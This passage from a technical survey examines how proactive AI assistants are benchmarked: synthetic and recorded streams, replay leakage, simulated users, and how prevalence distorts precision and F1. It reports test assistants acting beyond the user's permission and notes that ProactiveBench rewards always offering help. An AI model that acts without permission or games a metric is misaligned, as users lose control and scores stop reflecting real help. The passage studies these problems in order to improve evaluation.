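Here m is the mean gap and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the gaps vary around the mean. B is −1 for perfectly regular requests and approaches 1 for extreme bursts. If requests arrive at random at a constant average rate, s equals m and B is 0.

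Take a user who makes six requests, which leaves five gaps. If every gap is 10 minutes, then m = 10, s = 0 and B = −10/10 = −1. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 46 minutes, the mean is still 10, but s = 18 and B = 8/28, or about 0.29. (This uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of gaps. The paper uses the sample version, which divides by one fewer and would give 0.34 here. With thousands of gaps the two are almost the same.)

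The human records scored 0.787, which implies that the standard deviation of the gaps was more than eight times their mean. A version in which a language model decided when to make requests scored 0.166, which implies a standard deviation 1.4 times the mean. A power law, under which very long gaps remain fairly common, fitted the human gaps far better than an exponential curve, the pattern that random requests at a constant rate produce. The exponential curve fitted the model-made gaps better.

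This difference affects how hard a test is. After a burst of requests, a real user may want nothing for the rest of the day, and a good assistant must stay silent throughout. A stream with evenly spread needs has fewer such quiet periods, so it tests an assistant's restraint less. It also has fewer clusters of requests from the same episode that a single intervention might have covered.

The comparison does not test a full synthesis pipeline, however. Tang and colleagues kept the time points from the human records and let the model choose only whether to make a request at each one, so it invented no apps, messages or times. The model spread its requests too evenly even with realistic time points, which is a reason for caution about leaving timing to a language model. A pipeline that also invents the time points could do worse, while one that draws its gaps from measured human data could do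 much better.

### Training on real and synthetic examples

Tang and colleagues also compared the two sources as training material. They took 741 instances from their recordings, generated the same number of synthetic ones, and trained two small open models on each set. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning and LoRA, which uses less compute because it adjusts only a small number of added parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the models' decisions about when to help.

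| Model and method | Before training | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 57.3% | 62.1% | 74.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, LoRA | 57.3% | 60.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuning | 51.7% | 54.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, LoRA | 51.7% | 53.2% | 61.8% |

Models did better with real data than with synthetic data in every comparison, by between 8.6 and 11.9 percentage points. Real data also helped them identify what kind of help the user wanted. With fine-tuning, LLaMA reached 42.1% on that task with real data and 34.8% with synthetic data. Synthetic examples still improved on the untrained model in all four comparisons.

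The experiment favoured the real data because the test items came from the same collection as the real training items, with the same recording software, labelling model and kinds of user. A model trained on the real items could learn patterns specific to this dataset as well as anything general about people.

The synthetic examples followed a method built for a somewhat different purpose. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) trains agents with simulated users who have preferences about how an agent should interact with them. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that the method rewrites precise requests as vague ones, and the agent learns to ask clarifying questions only when necessary. This is good practice for handling unclear requests, but in ProAgentBench the user has made no request. The experiment shows that recordings from the target setting outperformed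 this particular kind of synthetic data. Synthetic data that imitated a month of screen activity might have narrowed the gap.

These results do not settle which source is better for evaluation, because data that is poor for training can still make a useful test, and vice versa. Yan and colleagues train on real and synthetic data together but draw every test item from the recordings, including items from ten users whom they left out of training. Unrealistic patterns in the synthetic data can therefore lower a model's score but cannot make the test easier.

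### Missing emergencies and planted needs

The strongest objection to recorded streams is that privacy filtering removes events that could justify an interruption. A user might forgive an interruption about a suspicious bank transfer or an abnormal test result, but banking and medical apps are the first to be excluded. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering may bias their dataset towards less sensitive work. Filtering also affects other apps. In the clinic example, the voicemail might show a child's name, a phone number and a remark about the child's health on an ordinary phone screen, and a working filter would blur or delete it. A test on what remained of the afternoon's record would reward an assistant for staying silent throughout.

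With synthesis, a tester can put such moments back without exposing a real child or waiting years for enough volunteers to live through one.

But events written for a test are usually there for a reason. The plots in *LifeBench* give its characters something to deal with. Oh and colleagues place unstated needs in their simulated days, and each scenario in the *Proactive Agent Research Environment* includes events that specify what the assistant is expected to do. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes a pipeline that starts from a task and plans any missing emails or calendar invitations to support it. Even the background can be too eventful, and the day planner in *Agent World Model in the Wild* is instructed to write a "realistic, busy-but-not-absurd day".

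If every odd message in a stream leads to a need, an assistant can score well by speaking whenever it sees an odd message. On a real phone, most odd messages don't lead to a need. ProEvent's failed plans and irrelevant chats are a good countermeasure because they look like needs but require no action. Entire days without a need would also help, but they would make the test more expensive and give the tester little to score except false alarms.

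Combining recorded and synthetic events can reduce the problem of timing. *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark of user behaviour logs, uses a language model to plan several weeks of activity from real demographic records. Where a real activity record falls within a planned time slot, the pipeline inserts it unchanged and prompts the model to write new records that are consistent with it in time, category and place. This can preserve some of the timing of real activity. But a bank alert that a privacy filter has deleted is not available to insert, so a tester who wants one in the stream still has to invent it and decide how often it should occur.

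## Replaying a stream: what the assistant remembers and whether the user reacts

A stream is only a list of events until a program plays it to an assistant. The core of that program is a short loop:

```
1  memory = empty
2  for each event, in time order:
3      deliver the event
4      decision = assistant(event, memory)
5      record the time and the decision
6      commit the event and the decision to memory
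7      advance the clock to the next event
8  join the record with the labels and score it
```

As written, the loop is a fixed replay. At 14:13 in the clinic example, line 3 delivers the voicemail, line 4 produces an alert and line 6 stores both. At 14:20 the alert is in the assistant's memory, so the assistant has no reason to repeat it. If the program stored events but not decisions, the assistant would have no record of the alert, and any repeat would be the tester's fault.

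The order of lines 4 and 6 also matters. If the missed call at 14:12 entered memory before the decision, a search for earlier calls from the school would return that same call, and the school's first call would look like its second. Li and colleagues avoid this by using the same order as the loop above.

The other test forms change a few lines:

| Line | Prefix checkpoint test | Fixed replay | Interactive simulation |
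|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs again before every checkpoint | Runs once | Runs once |
| 4 and 5 | Run only at the checkpoint | Run at every event | Run at every event |
| 6 | Stores events only | Stores events and decisions | Stores events, decisions and their results |
| 7 | Moves along the recording and stops at the checkpoint | Moves to the next recorded event | First lets the simulated user and apps respond, which can add, change or remove later events |

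The loop simplifies real life in two ways. Simulated time stops while the model runs, and the assistant can act only when an event arrives. The assistant could not check on the user at 14:25, for example, because no event arrives then. A tester can solve the second problem by letting the assistant schedule a wake-up, which enters the stream as an event. Proactivity-Gym, the multi-day test environment that Oh and colleagues built, includes a task that arises only if the assistant has arranged to check a shop's stock the next morning.

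### Keeping out the future and the answers

A recording contains the whole afternoon, so a replay can easily show the assistant events before they happen. Suppose the tester loads the full day's messages into the messaging app before the replay starts. At 14:13 the assistant searches the inbox for news of the child, finds the partner's text from 14:31 and stays silent. The tester would score this as a missed need, although the assistant reasoned well from information it should not have had.

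Other leaks are harder to notice. A user profile that summarises a whole month may include an illness that has not happened yet. The recordings behind ProAgentBench divide time into stretches in one app, each with a duration. If the loop delivers a stretch when it starts and includes the duration, it reveals to the assistant how long the user will stay in that app.

One check is to cut the recording after a chosen event, run the replay again and compare the decisions up to that point in both runs. With randomness switched off, the decisions should be identical, and a difference suggests that later data reached the assistant in the full replay.

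The second safeguard is to keep the labels in a separate file and join them to the decisions only after the run, as line 8 does. A field such as "distractor" in an event record would reveal the answer to the assistant. Some labels, such as the one for 14:20, also depend on what the assistant did earlier, so the tester needs the finished record before grading.

Oh and colleagues apply the same principle to a test of priorities. Each scenario includes a period when two tasks compete for limited time or resources. In some scenarios the user says there is room for only one task, and in others the assistant has to discover the conflict itself. The assistant never receives the testers' record of which two tasks compete. Two language models later grade the saved record of each run without knowing which model produced it. A check confirms that the evidence the graders cite appears in that record.

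### The text that the partner may never send

These safeguards don't address the main weakness of a fixed replay, which is that later events can't change when the user reacts to the assistant. Suppose the assistant alerts the user at 14:13. The user may call the school, learn that the partner is on the way, and then call the partner. The partner would then have no reason to send the 14:31 text, but the replay still includes it.

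That text does little harm, since the right response to it is still silence. The user's location is a bigger problem. In the recording, the user stays in the clinic until 14:40 because nobody has mentioned the child. An assistant that raised the alarm at 14:13 sees that the user apparently heard their child was ill and did not move. It might conclude that the user missed the alert and send another at 14:20. The tester then marks the second alert as a needless repeat, although it was a sensible response to what the assistant could see.

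The replay also cannot show whether an alert helped or a needless one did harm, because the recorded afternoon ends the same way whether or not the assistant alerts the user.

If no assistant was active during the recording, the events are realistic up to and including the new assistant's first intervention, because it has not yet done anything that could have changed them. After that, the assistant bases every decision on a history that might have gone differently. A fixed replay is therefore a fairer test of an assistant that rarely intervenes than of one that often does. The error is also smaller for interventions that change little, such as a note about a parcel.

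### Learning from interventions sent at random

Statistics offers a partial remedy if an earlier assistant intervened at random, with a known probability, and logged what the user did next. By chance, some of its choices match what a new assistant would have done in the same situation. The tester keeps those moments, discards the rest, and divides each remaining outcome by the probability of the logged choice. This method is called *inverse-probability weighting*:

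V = (1/n) × Σ (m<sub>t</sub> × y<sub>t</sub> / p<sub>t</sub>)

V is the estimated average outcome under the new assistant, and the sum runs over all *n* logged decision points. At decision point *t*, y<sub>t</sub> is the outcome, such as the number of steps the user walked afterwards, and p<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the old assistant would make the choice it made. The term m<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the new assistant would have made the same choice and 0 if not.

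Suppose a log has ten moments, and at each one the old assistant intervened with probability 0.6 and stayed silent with probability 0.4. The tester wants to know how many steps people would walk on average if the assistant never intervened. The old assistant stayed silent four times, and people then walked 200, 250, 250 and 300 steps, a total of 1,000. The tester weights each count by 1/0.4, or 2.5, so V = 2.5 × 1,000 / 10 = 250 steps.

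The estimate is correct on average, but it can be far off for any one log. If the old assistant had stayed silent only three times, with 250 steps after each, V would be 187.5, even though nobody walked less. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* removes this error but introduces a small bias. The variance is higher when probabilities are small. An assistant that intervened at 1% of moments would give each logged intervention a weight of 100, and a few unusual reactions could determine the result.

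The variance also grows when an outcome depends on several decisions, because the probabilities multiply. Bao, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting*, give the example of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. Every evening for 30 days, it sent each of 349 people a notification with probability 0.6. To estimate whether one notification makes people open the app within three days, the established method uses only cases where the app sent nothing on the next two evenings. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the method discards 84% of the data.

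Bao and colleagues recover some of the loss by no longer multiplying probabilities once a user has opened the app, since later events cannot change the outcome. In most of their simulations, this reduced the number of participants needed by 7% to 31%.

Reweighting the logs cannot show how users would react to a choice the old assistant never made. LifeTrace, the program that recorded computer use for ProAgentBench, never intervened, so its logs contain no reactions to reweight. Randomizing interventions also raises an ethical problem in emergencies, because an assistant should not decide at random whether to tell a parent about a sick child. The method suits frequent, low-stakes interventions.

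### HeartSteps: a suggestion that worked less and less

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk, is a real example of this kind. Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, tested it on 44 adults for six weeks in a *micro-randomised trial*, where each person is repeatedly randomised to receive an intervention or not.

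*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the design. Each participant chose five times of day, such as lunchtime or the evening commute. At each time, the app suggested a short walk with probability 0.3, suggested a brief movement to break up sitting with probability 0.3, and sent nothing with probability 0.4. It never sent a suggestion if the phone's sensors indicated that the person was driving or already walking. A wristband counted steps over the next 30 minutes. The researchers chose that window because they thought 15 minutes was too short for people to act and worried that an hour would add too much unrelated walking.

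The probabilities came from a pilot. The team had planned for two suggestions a day, but about one a day went unseen because the phone was in a bag or coat pocket. They raised the average to three so that people would see two. A replay in which the user sees every suggestion would not reveal this problem.

A suggestion of either type raised the step count by 14% on average, or 35 steps above a mean of 253, but that result is uncertain (p = 0.06). The evidence was much stronger for the increase at the start of the trial, which was 66%, or 167 steps (p < 0.01), and then declined. Walking suggestions raised the count more, by 24% on average and 107% at the start, but their effect also declined. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

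*Habituation*, in which people respond less to a notification the more often they receive it, could explain the decline. But participants all received suggestions at a similar rate, so the effect of repetition is hard to separate from the fading novelty of the app. The effect also shrank in a six-week trial of daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity among 93 students, where a message initially added 729 steps a day. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a systematic review, reports that four micro-randomised trials found a short-term effect and three did not.

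HeartSteps is well suited to inverse-probability weighting. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that 37 people completed the trial, with at least 210 decision points each, or at least 7,770 in all. According to *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024), the decision points were at least 90 minutes apart. A 30-minute outcome therefore ends before the next suggestion, so the weight for each moment uses only one probability.

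Longer outcomes are much harder to estimate. Bao and colleagues also look for an effect over 24 hours, during which the app could send four more suggestions. If a person is available every time, the chance that the app sends none of them is 0.4<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.6%, so the established method would discard about 97% of the data. Evaluating a whole six-week stream this way is impractical, because a log would have to match the new assistant's choice at all 210 decision points. Even with a 0.6 chance of a match at each point, the chance of matching at all of them is less than one in 10<sup>46</sup>.

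Weighting one decision at a time avoids that problem, but it only estimates what would happen if the assistant followed the trial's own rule up to a certain moment and then made a different choice. Users of an assistant that sent one suggestion a week would be less tired of notifications than anyone in the HeartSteps log, so the trial cannot show how they would respond.

### PARE: a simulated phone and its owner

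An interactive simulation lets the history change. The *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE), published in April 2026, models each phone app as a *finite state machine*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state is a screen, and the simulated user can do only what the current screen allows. To send a message, the user opens the app, finds the conversation, opens it and writes. The assistant skips the screens and calls the app's functions directly.

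Two language models play the user and the assistant. They take turns, and the user goes first. The user sees shortened notifications, as on a real phone, while the assistant receives the full content. On its turn, the assistant can read information from the apps, and must then either wait or propose a task. If the user accepts, the assistant carries out the task. If the user declines, the assistant goes back to watching.

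PARE's benchmark has 143 tasks in nine apps, including email, calendar, shopping and taxi booking. A coding agent generated the tasks, software checked that each one could run, and the researchers reviewed them. A run lasts at most ten turns. Seven models attempted every task four times:

| Model | Success rate | Success in all four runs | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
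| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

The strongest of these models date from 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to the best current assistants. The differences between columns are more informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude completed the same share of tasks, but Gemini made proposals about one and a half times as often. Qwen was better at noticing what to do than at doing it, since its user accepted most of its proposals but it completed fewer than one task in five.

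PARE also detects proposals that come too early. An assistant may read a whole email and propose a meeting while the user has seen only the subject line. The simulated user can then ignore the proposal and open the email first. This happened with 17.8% of Claude's proposals and 74.7% of Gemma's. A fixed replay cannot measure this, because it depends on what the user does after the proposal. The ten-turn limit cut off between 62% and 80% of these cases before the user decided, so it is unclear how many the user would have accepted.

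The simulated user starts with a description of the goal, such as putting a meeting with Alice on the calendar. PARE is therefore better at testing whether an assistant can help with something the user already intends to do than whether it can tell the user something they don't know. A clinic scenario built this way would tell the parent about the child at the start, so the alert would have no purpose. The runs are also too short to show whether a bad proposal on Monday affects the user's behaviour on Tuesday.

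### Proactivity-Gym: a week or more of consequences

Proactivity-Gym, from September 2026, covers longer periods. Oh and colleagues wrote ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, in areas such as travel, research and shopping. Each scenario has three versions of the user. The Reviewer wants to approve changes, the Planner lets the assistant prepare more of the work, and the Operator lets it carry out specified actions.

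In one scenario, the user asks on Monday about the price of a computer monitor. The assistant should work out which monitor and cable fit the user's laptop, and return on Tuesday to check the stock. If it places an order, photos on Friday show that the wrong cable has arrived. On Sunday the monitor's price falls by £15. The user can claim the difference if they bought the monitor on Tuesday, or buy it at the lower price if they didn't. The right action on Sunday therefore depends on what the assistant did on Tuesday, which the environment tracks. The score covers only the tasks that arise in each run, so an assistant that never ordered the monitor is not graded on the delivery.

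Fixed rules determine whether the simulated user approves a request, based on the requested action, the time, the type of user, earlier decisions and the user's current trust in the assistant. A language model then puts the decision into words but cannot grant further permission. This makes the user's decisions more predictable than in PARE, where a language model decides whether to accept. It also means that any loss of trust follows rules the researchers wrote.

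The researchers tested 23 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. Each combination completed 90 runs. Three of the measures were:

- *Task capability*, from 0 to 100, scores how well the assistant recognises needs and does the work.
- *Temporal allocation* is the share of runs in which the assistant deals with the urgent one of two competing tasks and explicitly postpones the other.
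- *Depth agreement* is the share of tasks in which the assistant goes as far as the user wants, whether that means preparing something, suggesting it or carrying it out.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average task capability of 65.1, but it reached only 51.7% on temporal allocation and 52.4% on depth agreement. Every other model averaged below 20% on temporal allocation. These temporal allocation scores understate how well the models set priorities, because an assistant earned no credit if it said nothing about the second task. Across all combinations, the assistants chose the urgent task in 44.3% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 10.8%. The two grading models also disagreed about which runs deserved credit, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

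Across individual runs, task capability had a correlation of 0.31 with temporal allocation and 0.34 with depth agreement. It therefore accounts for only about 10% to 12% of the variation in either measure (the square of each correlation). An assistant can do good work in a run and still choose the wrong moment or act without permission.

The correlations are much higher, about 0.76 and 0.87, when calculated from the published averages of the 23 combinations. Each run contains only one test of temporal allocation, so chance heavily affects the result, and averaging over 90 runs removes much of that noise. A more capable model is therefore likely to be better at scheduling and at judging how far to go, even though one good run is weak evidence of either.

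Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people, mostly students, to read logs of an assistant's work over a simulated week. The participants put themselves in the user's place and rated their trust on a five-point scale on days 2, 4 and 7. The assistant's work was always correct, but it sometimes did more, or less, than the user wanted. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when a misjudged intervention followed an appropriate one, and rose by an average of 1.27 when the order was reversed. In a week with one misjudged intervention between two appropriate ones, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43.

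These are large changes, but the participants only read about the assistant. They did not use it over time or decide whether to keep using it. The mistakes were also blatant. In one log, the user tells the assistant always to ask before adding a review session to the calendar, and it adds one without asking. People might forgive a misjudgement more readily if they had given no clear instruction.

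### Simulated users are not people

A simulation replaces events that ignore the assistant with reactions that someone has had to invent. PARE's developers acknowledge that their simulated users may not reproduce human fatigue, emotions or multitasking, and do not differ in how much they trust an assistant. They also tested how much the simulated user matters, by running 50 tasks with three different models in that role. The table shows success rates:

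| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* concludes that the assistants rank in the same order regardless of which model simulates the user, but its success rates do not support this. Claude leads Gemini by 10.5 points with one simulated user, ties with it with another and trails it by 8 points with the third. The conclusion holds better for accepted proposals, where Claude comes first with all three users. The same assistant also has the lowest success rate with all three. A simulation may therefore distinguish strong assistants from weak ones without reliably ranking the strong ones.

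Language models may also react too mildly to some mistakes. In Proactivity-Gym, models rated how far a user would trust each assistant. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with task capability but only 0.23 with depth agreement. The human participants lost trust even when the work was correct and only the depth was wrong. The comparison is indirect, because the people and the models did not rate the same logs. But it suggests that a simulated user whose trust is set by a language model could be too forgiving of an assistant that acts without permission.

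Testers can check whether a simulated user reacts to the assistant. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users of coding assistants from recorded sessions and replays 89 tasks twice, once with the assistant's observed behaviour and once with more proactive behaviour. If the user adapts, the proactive replay should achieve more, need fewer messages from the user, or both. With the paper's own simulated users, the proactive replay needed fewer messages in 43% of tasks, or 52% when those users were built without a profile of the user's style. With another simulator, SWE-Together, the proactive replay achieved more but needed extra messages in 25% of tasks, possibly because the simulated users kept asking for things the assistant had already done.

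Recordings can reduce how much of a test needs to be simulated. A tester could play the clinic recording unchanged until the assistant first intervenes, then have a simulated user take over. The events before that point would be real, and repeating the test with different simulated users could show how much the later results depend on the choice of user.

Trials with real people can also be used to check simulated users. Simulated HeartSteps users, for example, should walk about 167 extra steps after an early suggestion and respond much less as the weeks go on. If they still respond as strongly in the sixth week, the simulation will overstate the value of an assistant that keeps sending suggestions.

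## How choosing the test moments changes the error rates

Even when a replay leaks nothing and the simulated user is realistic, the scores depend on which moments the tester counts. Testers have good reason to favour moments when help is due, because people usually need no help in a random minute of their day, and labelling thousands of these minutes costs money but reveals little about whether an assistant can recognise a need. Many tests therefore contain a much higher proportion of moments that warrant intervention than ordinary use does. This need not distort recall or the false positive rate, but it changes precision and F1 a great deal.

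### From prevalence to precision

Let *r* be recall, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the prevalence, and suppose an assistant faces *N* decision points. Help is due at *pN* of them, and the assistant speaks at *rpN*. The other (1 − *p*)*N* call for silence, and it speaks at *f*(1 − *p*)*N*. Precision is the warranted share of all the times it speaks, so *N* cancels out:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

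The formula treats each decision point where help is due as one opportunity. It can be checked against published results from ProactiveStream, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built from recordings of physical activity, homes and software projects. The prevalence in its home streams is 11.7%. In the main comparison, the researchers' own assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, had a recall of 73.7% and a false positive rate of 10.3% on those streams. The formula gives a precision of 48.7%, and the published figure is 48.6%.

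When an assistant should stay silent at the vast majority of moments, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alerts than useful ones.

### One result at four prevalences

ProAgentBench requires a model to determine from the last five minutes of computer activity whether the user needs help now. Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model its maker has since replaced, without worked examples ("zero-shot"). Its accuracy was 64.4%, its precision 60.8% and its recall 81.1%. These three figures determine the test's prevalence and the model's false positive rate.

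1. With a precision of 60.8%, the model makes 0.392 / 0.608 = 0.645 false alerts for every warranted one.
2. Warranted alerts make up 0.811*p* of all test moments, so false alerts make up 0.645 × 0.811*p* = 0.523*p*.
3. Missed needs make up the remaining 0.189*p* of the moments when help is due.
4. Together these errors must equal the error rate of 35.6%, so 0.712*p* = 0.356 and *p* = 0.50.
5. The other half of the moments call for silence, so *f* = (0.523 × 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.52.

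The test is therefore balanced, and the model interrupted at about half of the moments when it should have stayed silent. The next table shows what happens as prevalence falls if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Apart from the published precision and F1 in the top row, its figures are calculated rather than measured.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1 if the assistant always intervenes |
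|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test) | 60.8% | 69.5% | 66.7% |
| 25.3% (the full log) | 34% | 48% | 40% |
| 10% | 15% | 25% | 18% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 2% |

The 25.3% is the share of logged events that involve a language model, since ProAgentBench defines a need for help as such an event. The lower values are round numbers that represent an assistant looking for rarer needs.

Suppose a user's day contains 1,000 events and 10 of them warrant an intervention. The assistant would send about 8 useful alerts and 518 false ones, or 64 false alerts for each useful one. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 52% to about 0.8% for half of its alerts to be warranted.

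These figures may be too pessimistic, because Tang and colleagues chose *hard negatives*, moments that call for silence but resemble real requests, and left out easier moments, such as periods when the user was inactive. A model that speaks at half of the hard negatives may speak much less often while its user is watching a film. Choosing hard negatives lowers precision, while balancing the test raises it.

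The published scores don't show which effect is larger, but they are enough to calculate where the two cancel out. Precision would stay at 60.8% if the false positive rate on ordinary moments were about 18% at the log's own prevalence, or 0.5% at a prevalence of 1%. Leaving out the easy moments might plausibly explain a drop from 52% to 18%, but a drop to 0.5% would require the model to be almost silent during ordinary activity.

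### The score for never staying silent

An assistant that intervenes at every decision point catches every need, so its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

At a prevalence of 50%, a model that always predicts the positive class has an F1 of 66.7%, so the baseline for any F1 on a balanced test is 66.7%, not zero. The table gives the zero-shot scores on ProAgentBench, with false positive rates calculated as above.

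| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 93.4% | 75% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 81.1% | 52% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 96.2% | 86% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0% | 97.0% | 91% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 85.7% | 71% | 66.7% |
| *Always intervening* | 50% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 94.4% | 91% | 66.1% |

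The best model beats always interrupting by only three points. Qwen3-Max ranks above DeepSeek on F1 even though it interrupts at three quarters of the quiet moments, compared with about half for DeepSeek. This order depends on the share of test moments that call for an interruption. If that share were 25.3%, as in the log, and each model kept the same recall and false positive rate, DeepSeek would lead by 48% to 45%.

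Tang and colleagues also tried two common prompting methods. *Self-consistency*, which combines several sampled answers, raised F1 by at most 1.4 points. With *chain-of-thought* prompting, where the model reasons in writing before it answers, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek both reached 71.3%, the highest F1 of any prompted model. But the accuracy, precision and recall reported for those two runs imply a prevalence of about 55% or 56% instead of 50%, for unclear reasons. At that prevalence, always intervening would score 71% to 72%, so neither model did better than that. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, which then caught only 17.1% of needs while speaking at about 35% of the quiet moments.

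Fine-tuning on real recordings helped more, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 74.0% and its F1 to 78.5%. If the test was balanced, the model's recall was about 95% and its false positive rate about 47%, down from 71%. At those rates, if 1% of moments warranted an alert, still only 2% of the model's alerts would be warranted.

The best model that Lu and colleagues trained for ProactiveBench in 2024 had a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.5%. With perfect recall, F1 depends only on precision, so an assistant that made an offer at every event and had the same share of its offers accepted would get the same F1.

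ProactiveBench also makes high recall easy to reach. It counts a wrong offer as a false positive rather than a missed need, so an assistant can avoid missed needs by always offering something, however unsuitable.

In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this with a more recent model, Qwen3-8B, which had a recall of 99% and a precision of 15% on the benchmark.

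Some newer models are more selective about when to make an offer, but F1 hardly reflects this. With the benchmark's original instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 of 74.4% and GPT-5.4 had 73.5%. Judging from their other scores, Claude made an offer at about 61% of the events and GPT-5.4 at about 84%. A user would notice that difference far more than the one-point gap in F1.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the choice of moment contributes to the score. They built a small model, called a *trigger*, that decides when to call a language model and supplies a list of relevant files, apps and searches. Mean F1 across 14 language models was 74.0% with the trigger, and 70.7% when they kept the list but called the language model at every event. Replacing the list with random items, while keeping the trigger's timing, lowered F1 by 8.6 points. On this benchmark, knowing what to offer therefore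 matters more than timing. Two small models that the researchers called at every event scored 68.0% and 68.5%, above the best result from 2024.

### Who decides how common needs are

The always-intervening score is easy to calculate from the prevalence, but the prevalence depends on how the tester labels the events. Liu and colleagues found that about 24% of ProactiveBench's test events require an offer and about 51% accept silence. The 51% includes about 14% of all events where silence is required because the annotations reject every offer. At the other roughly 37%, the assistant can either stay silent or make a suitable offer. About a quarter of the events neither strictly require an offer nor accept silence.

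A tester must convert these labels to yes or no, and each way of converting them gives a different prevalence. The last column assumes that every offer is suitable.

| Events that count as needing help | Prevalence | F1 if the assistant always intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Those that require an offer | 24% | 39% |
| Those where the benchmark's reward model rejects silence | 34% | 51% |
| All those that do not accept silence | 49% | 66% |
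| All those that do not require silence | 86% | 92% |

An F1 of 60% would look good under the first definition and terrible under the last. Whether an assistant makes a mistake by speaking at an optional event depends on the tester's definition. Only about 33 of the 233 events (14%) clearly require silence, which is a small sample for testing restraint.

Liu and colleagues derived labels for the training data from its proposed tasks, and 88% of them marked help as needed. When the reward model labeled training events instead, the share was 55%. A model trained on data where help is nearly always needed sees few examples of when to stay silent. This may partly explain why the models that Lu and colleagues trained spoke at nearly every event, although several untrained models did too.

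Human judgement also varies. In a check on ProactiveStream, a separate team of three reviewers relabelled 150 consecutive events from one stream of each type. Li and colleagues then scored the same recorded decisions against both sets of labels.

| Stream | Needs, earlier labels | Needs, new labels | F1, earlier labels | F1, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 36 (24%) | 27 (18%) | 42.6% | 42.5% |
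| Home | 28 (19%) | 15 (10%) | 68.7% | 55.6% |
| Software project | 24 (16%) | 34 (23%) | 57.6% | 47.4% |

The earlier counts result from how many labels the new team added or removed. In the home stream, the new team found about half as many needs, and the assistant's F1 fell by 13 points although none of its decisions had changed. In the software stream, F1 fell even though prevalence rose, because the assistant had missed many of the needs the new team added. Correcting for prevalence alone would not reconcile the two sets of labels.

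Prevalence also depends on what counts as one event. Li and colleagues combined ten-minute blocks of sensor records from the homes into 50-minute segments, with a 40-minute segment at the end of each day. That makes 29 events a day, or 1,624 over 14 days in four homes, of which 190 call for an intervention. If they had kept the ten-minute blocks, the same 190 interventions would be spread over 8,064 events, and prevalence would fall from 11.7% to 2.4%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would drop from about 49% to 15%, because the assistant would have more chances to interrupt unnecessarily. In practice, the false positive rate would probably change too, since ten minutes of sensor readings contain less evidence than 50.

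Similarly, ProAgentBench divides its events by app rather than by task, so its 25.3% is not a count of separate needs.

### Busy episodes and days without a need

A test can overstate the prevalence of needs in two ways, which require different remedies. *Inflation within an episode* occurs when the tester samples moments close to a known need and skips the uneventful ones around it. *Inflation across episodes* occurs when every scenario in the test contains a need, although most stretches of ordinary life contain none.

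In the clinic example, an assistant that speaks at 14:06 and 14:13 has a precision of 50% over the eight events, where prevalence is one in eight. If the tester keeps only the missed call at 14:12 and the voicemail at 14:13, prevalence rises to one in two. The assistant stays silent at the missed call and speaks at the voicemail, so its precision rises to 100%. This inflation within an episode happens because the test no longer includes the false alert about the group chat at 14:06.

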